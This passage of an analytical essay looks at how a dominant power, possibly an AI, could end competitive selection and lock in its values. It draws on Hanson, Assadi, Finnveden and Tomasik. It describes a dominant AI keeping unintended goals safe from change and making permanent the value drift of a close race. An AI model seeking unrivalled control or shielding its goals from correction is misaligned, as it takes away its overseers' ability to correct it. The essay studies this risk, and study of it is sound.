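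A ruler that foresaw this might forbid settlement of distant places, which is one of Hanson's objections to a single global system. The ruler would keep control but give up nearly all the universe's resources. It might also send out only simple machines that couldn't learn or change, although they would cope less well with surprises.

The last limit is that competitive selection would return whenever civilisations from different planets met, a point Assadi credits to Finnveden. Each civilisation would then be one unit among several, and the covariance term would no longer be zero. Hanson expects a civilisation that spreads through space to meet others like itself in roughly a billion years. The shogunate had only about 250 years before the warships came, and it had let its weapons fall far behind. A dominant AI could keep improving its weapons while holding its values fixed. If defence is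 easier than attack at that level of technology, it might not have to give up anything it cared about.

### Which values the winner would keep

All these methods, including the twenty-one copies, would protect a cruel or pointless goal as reliably as a kind one. If a European empire had been able to fix its values permanently in 1700, it would very likely have kept slavery.

A dominant AI might not have human values. If its developers failed to give it the goals they intended, it would protect the unintended ones from change. Tomasik, who is mainly concerned with suffering, thinks that ending Darwinian competition on a large scale would probably not end suffering. A power without rivals might run vast simulations of evolving life, or use minds that learn through something like pain. Even so, Tomasik is more hopeful about a future without such competition, because less wasteful rivalry might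 leave more room for exchanges that benefit both sides.

The timing of an end to selection also matters. Assadi points out that competition can change what decision-makers value before anyone can stop it, and the future they then choose will reflect those changes. An AI that won a close race would have come from a developer that kept up with its rivals, perhaps by testing its systems less or giving them more freedom than it would have liked. If that AI then ended selection, it would make permanent whatever changes the race had made to its goals.
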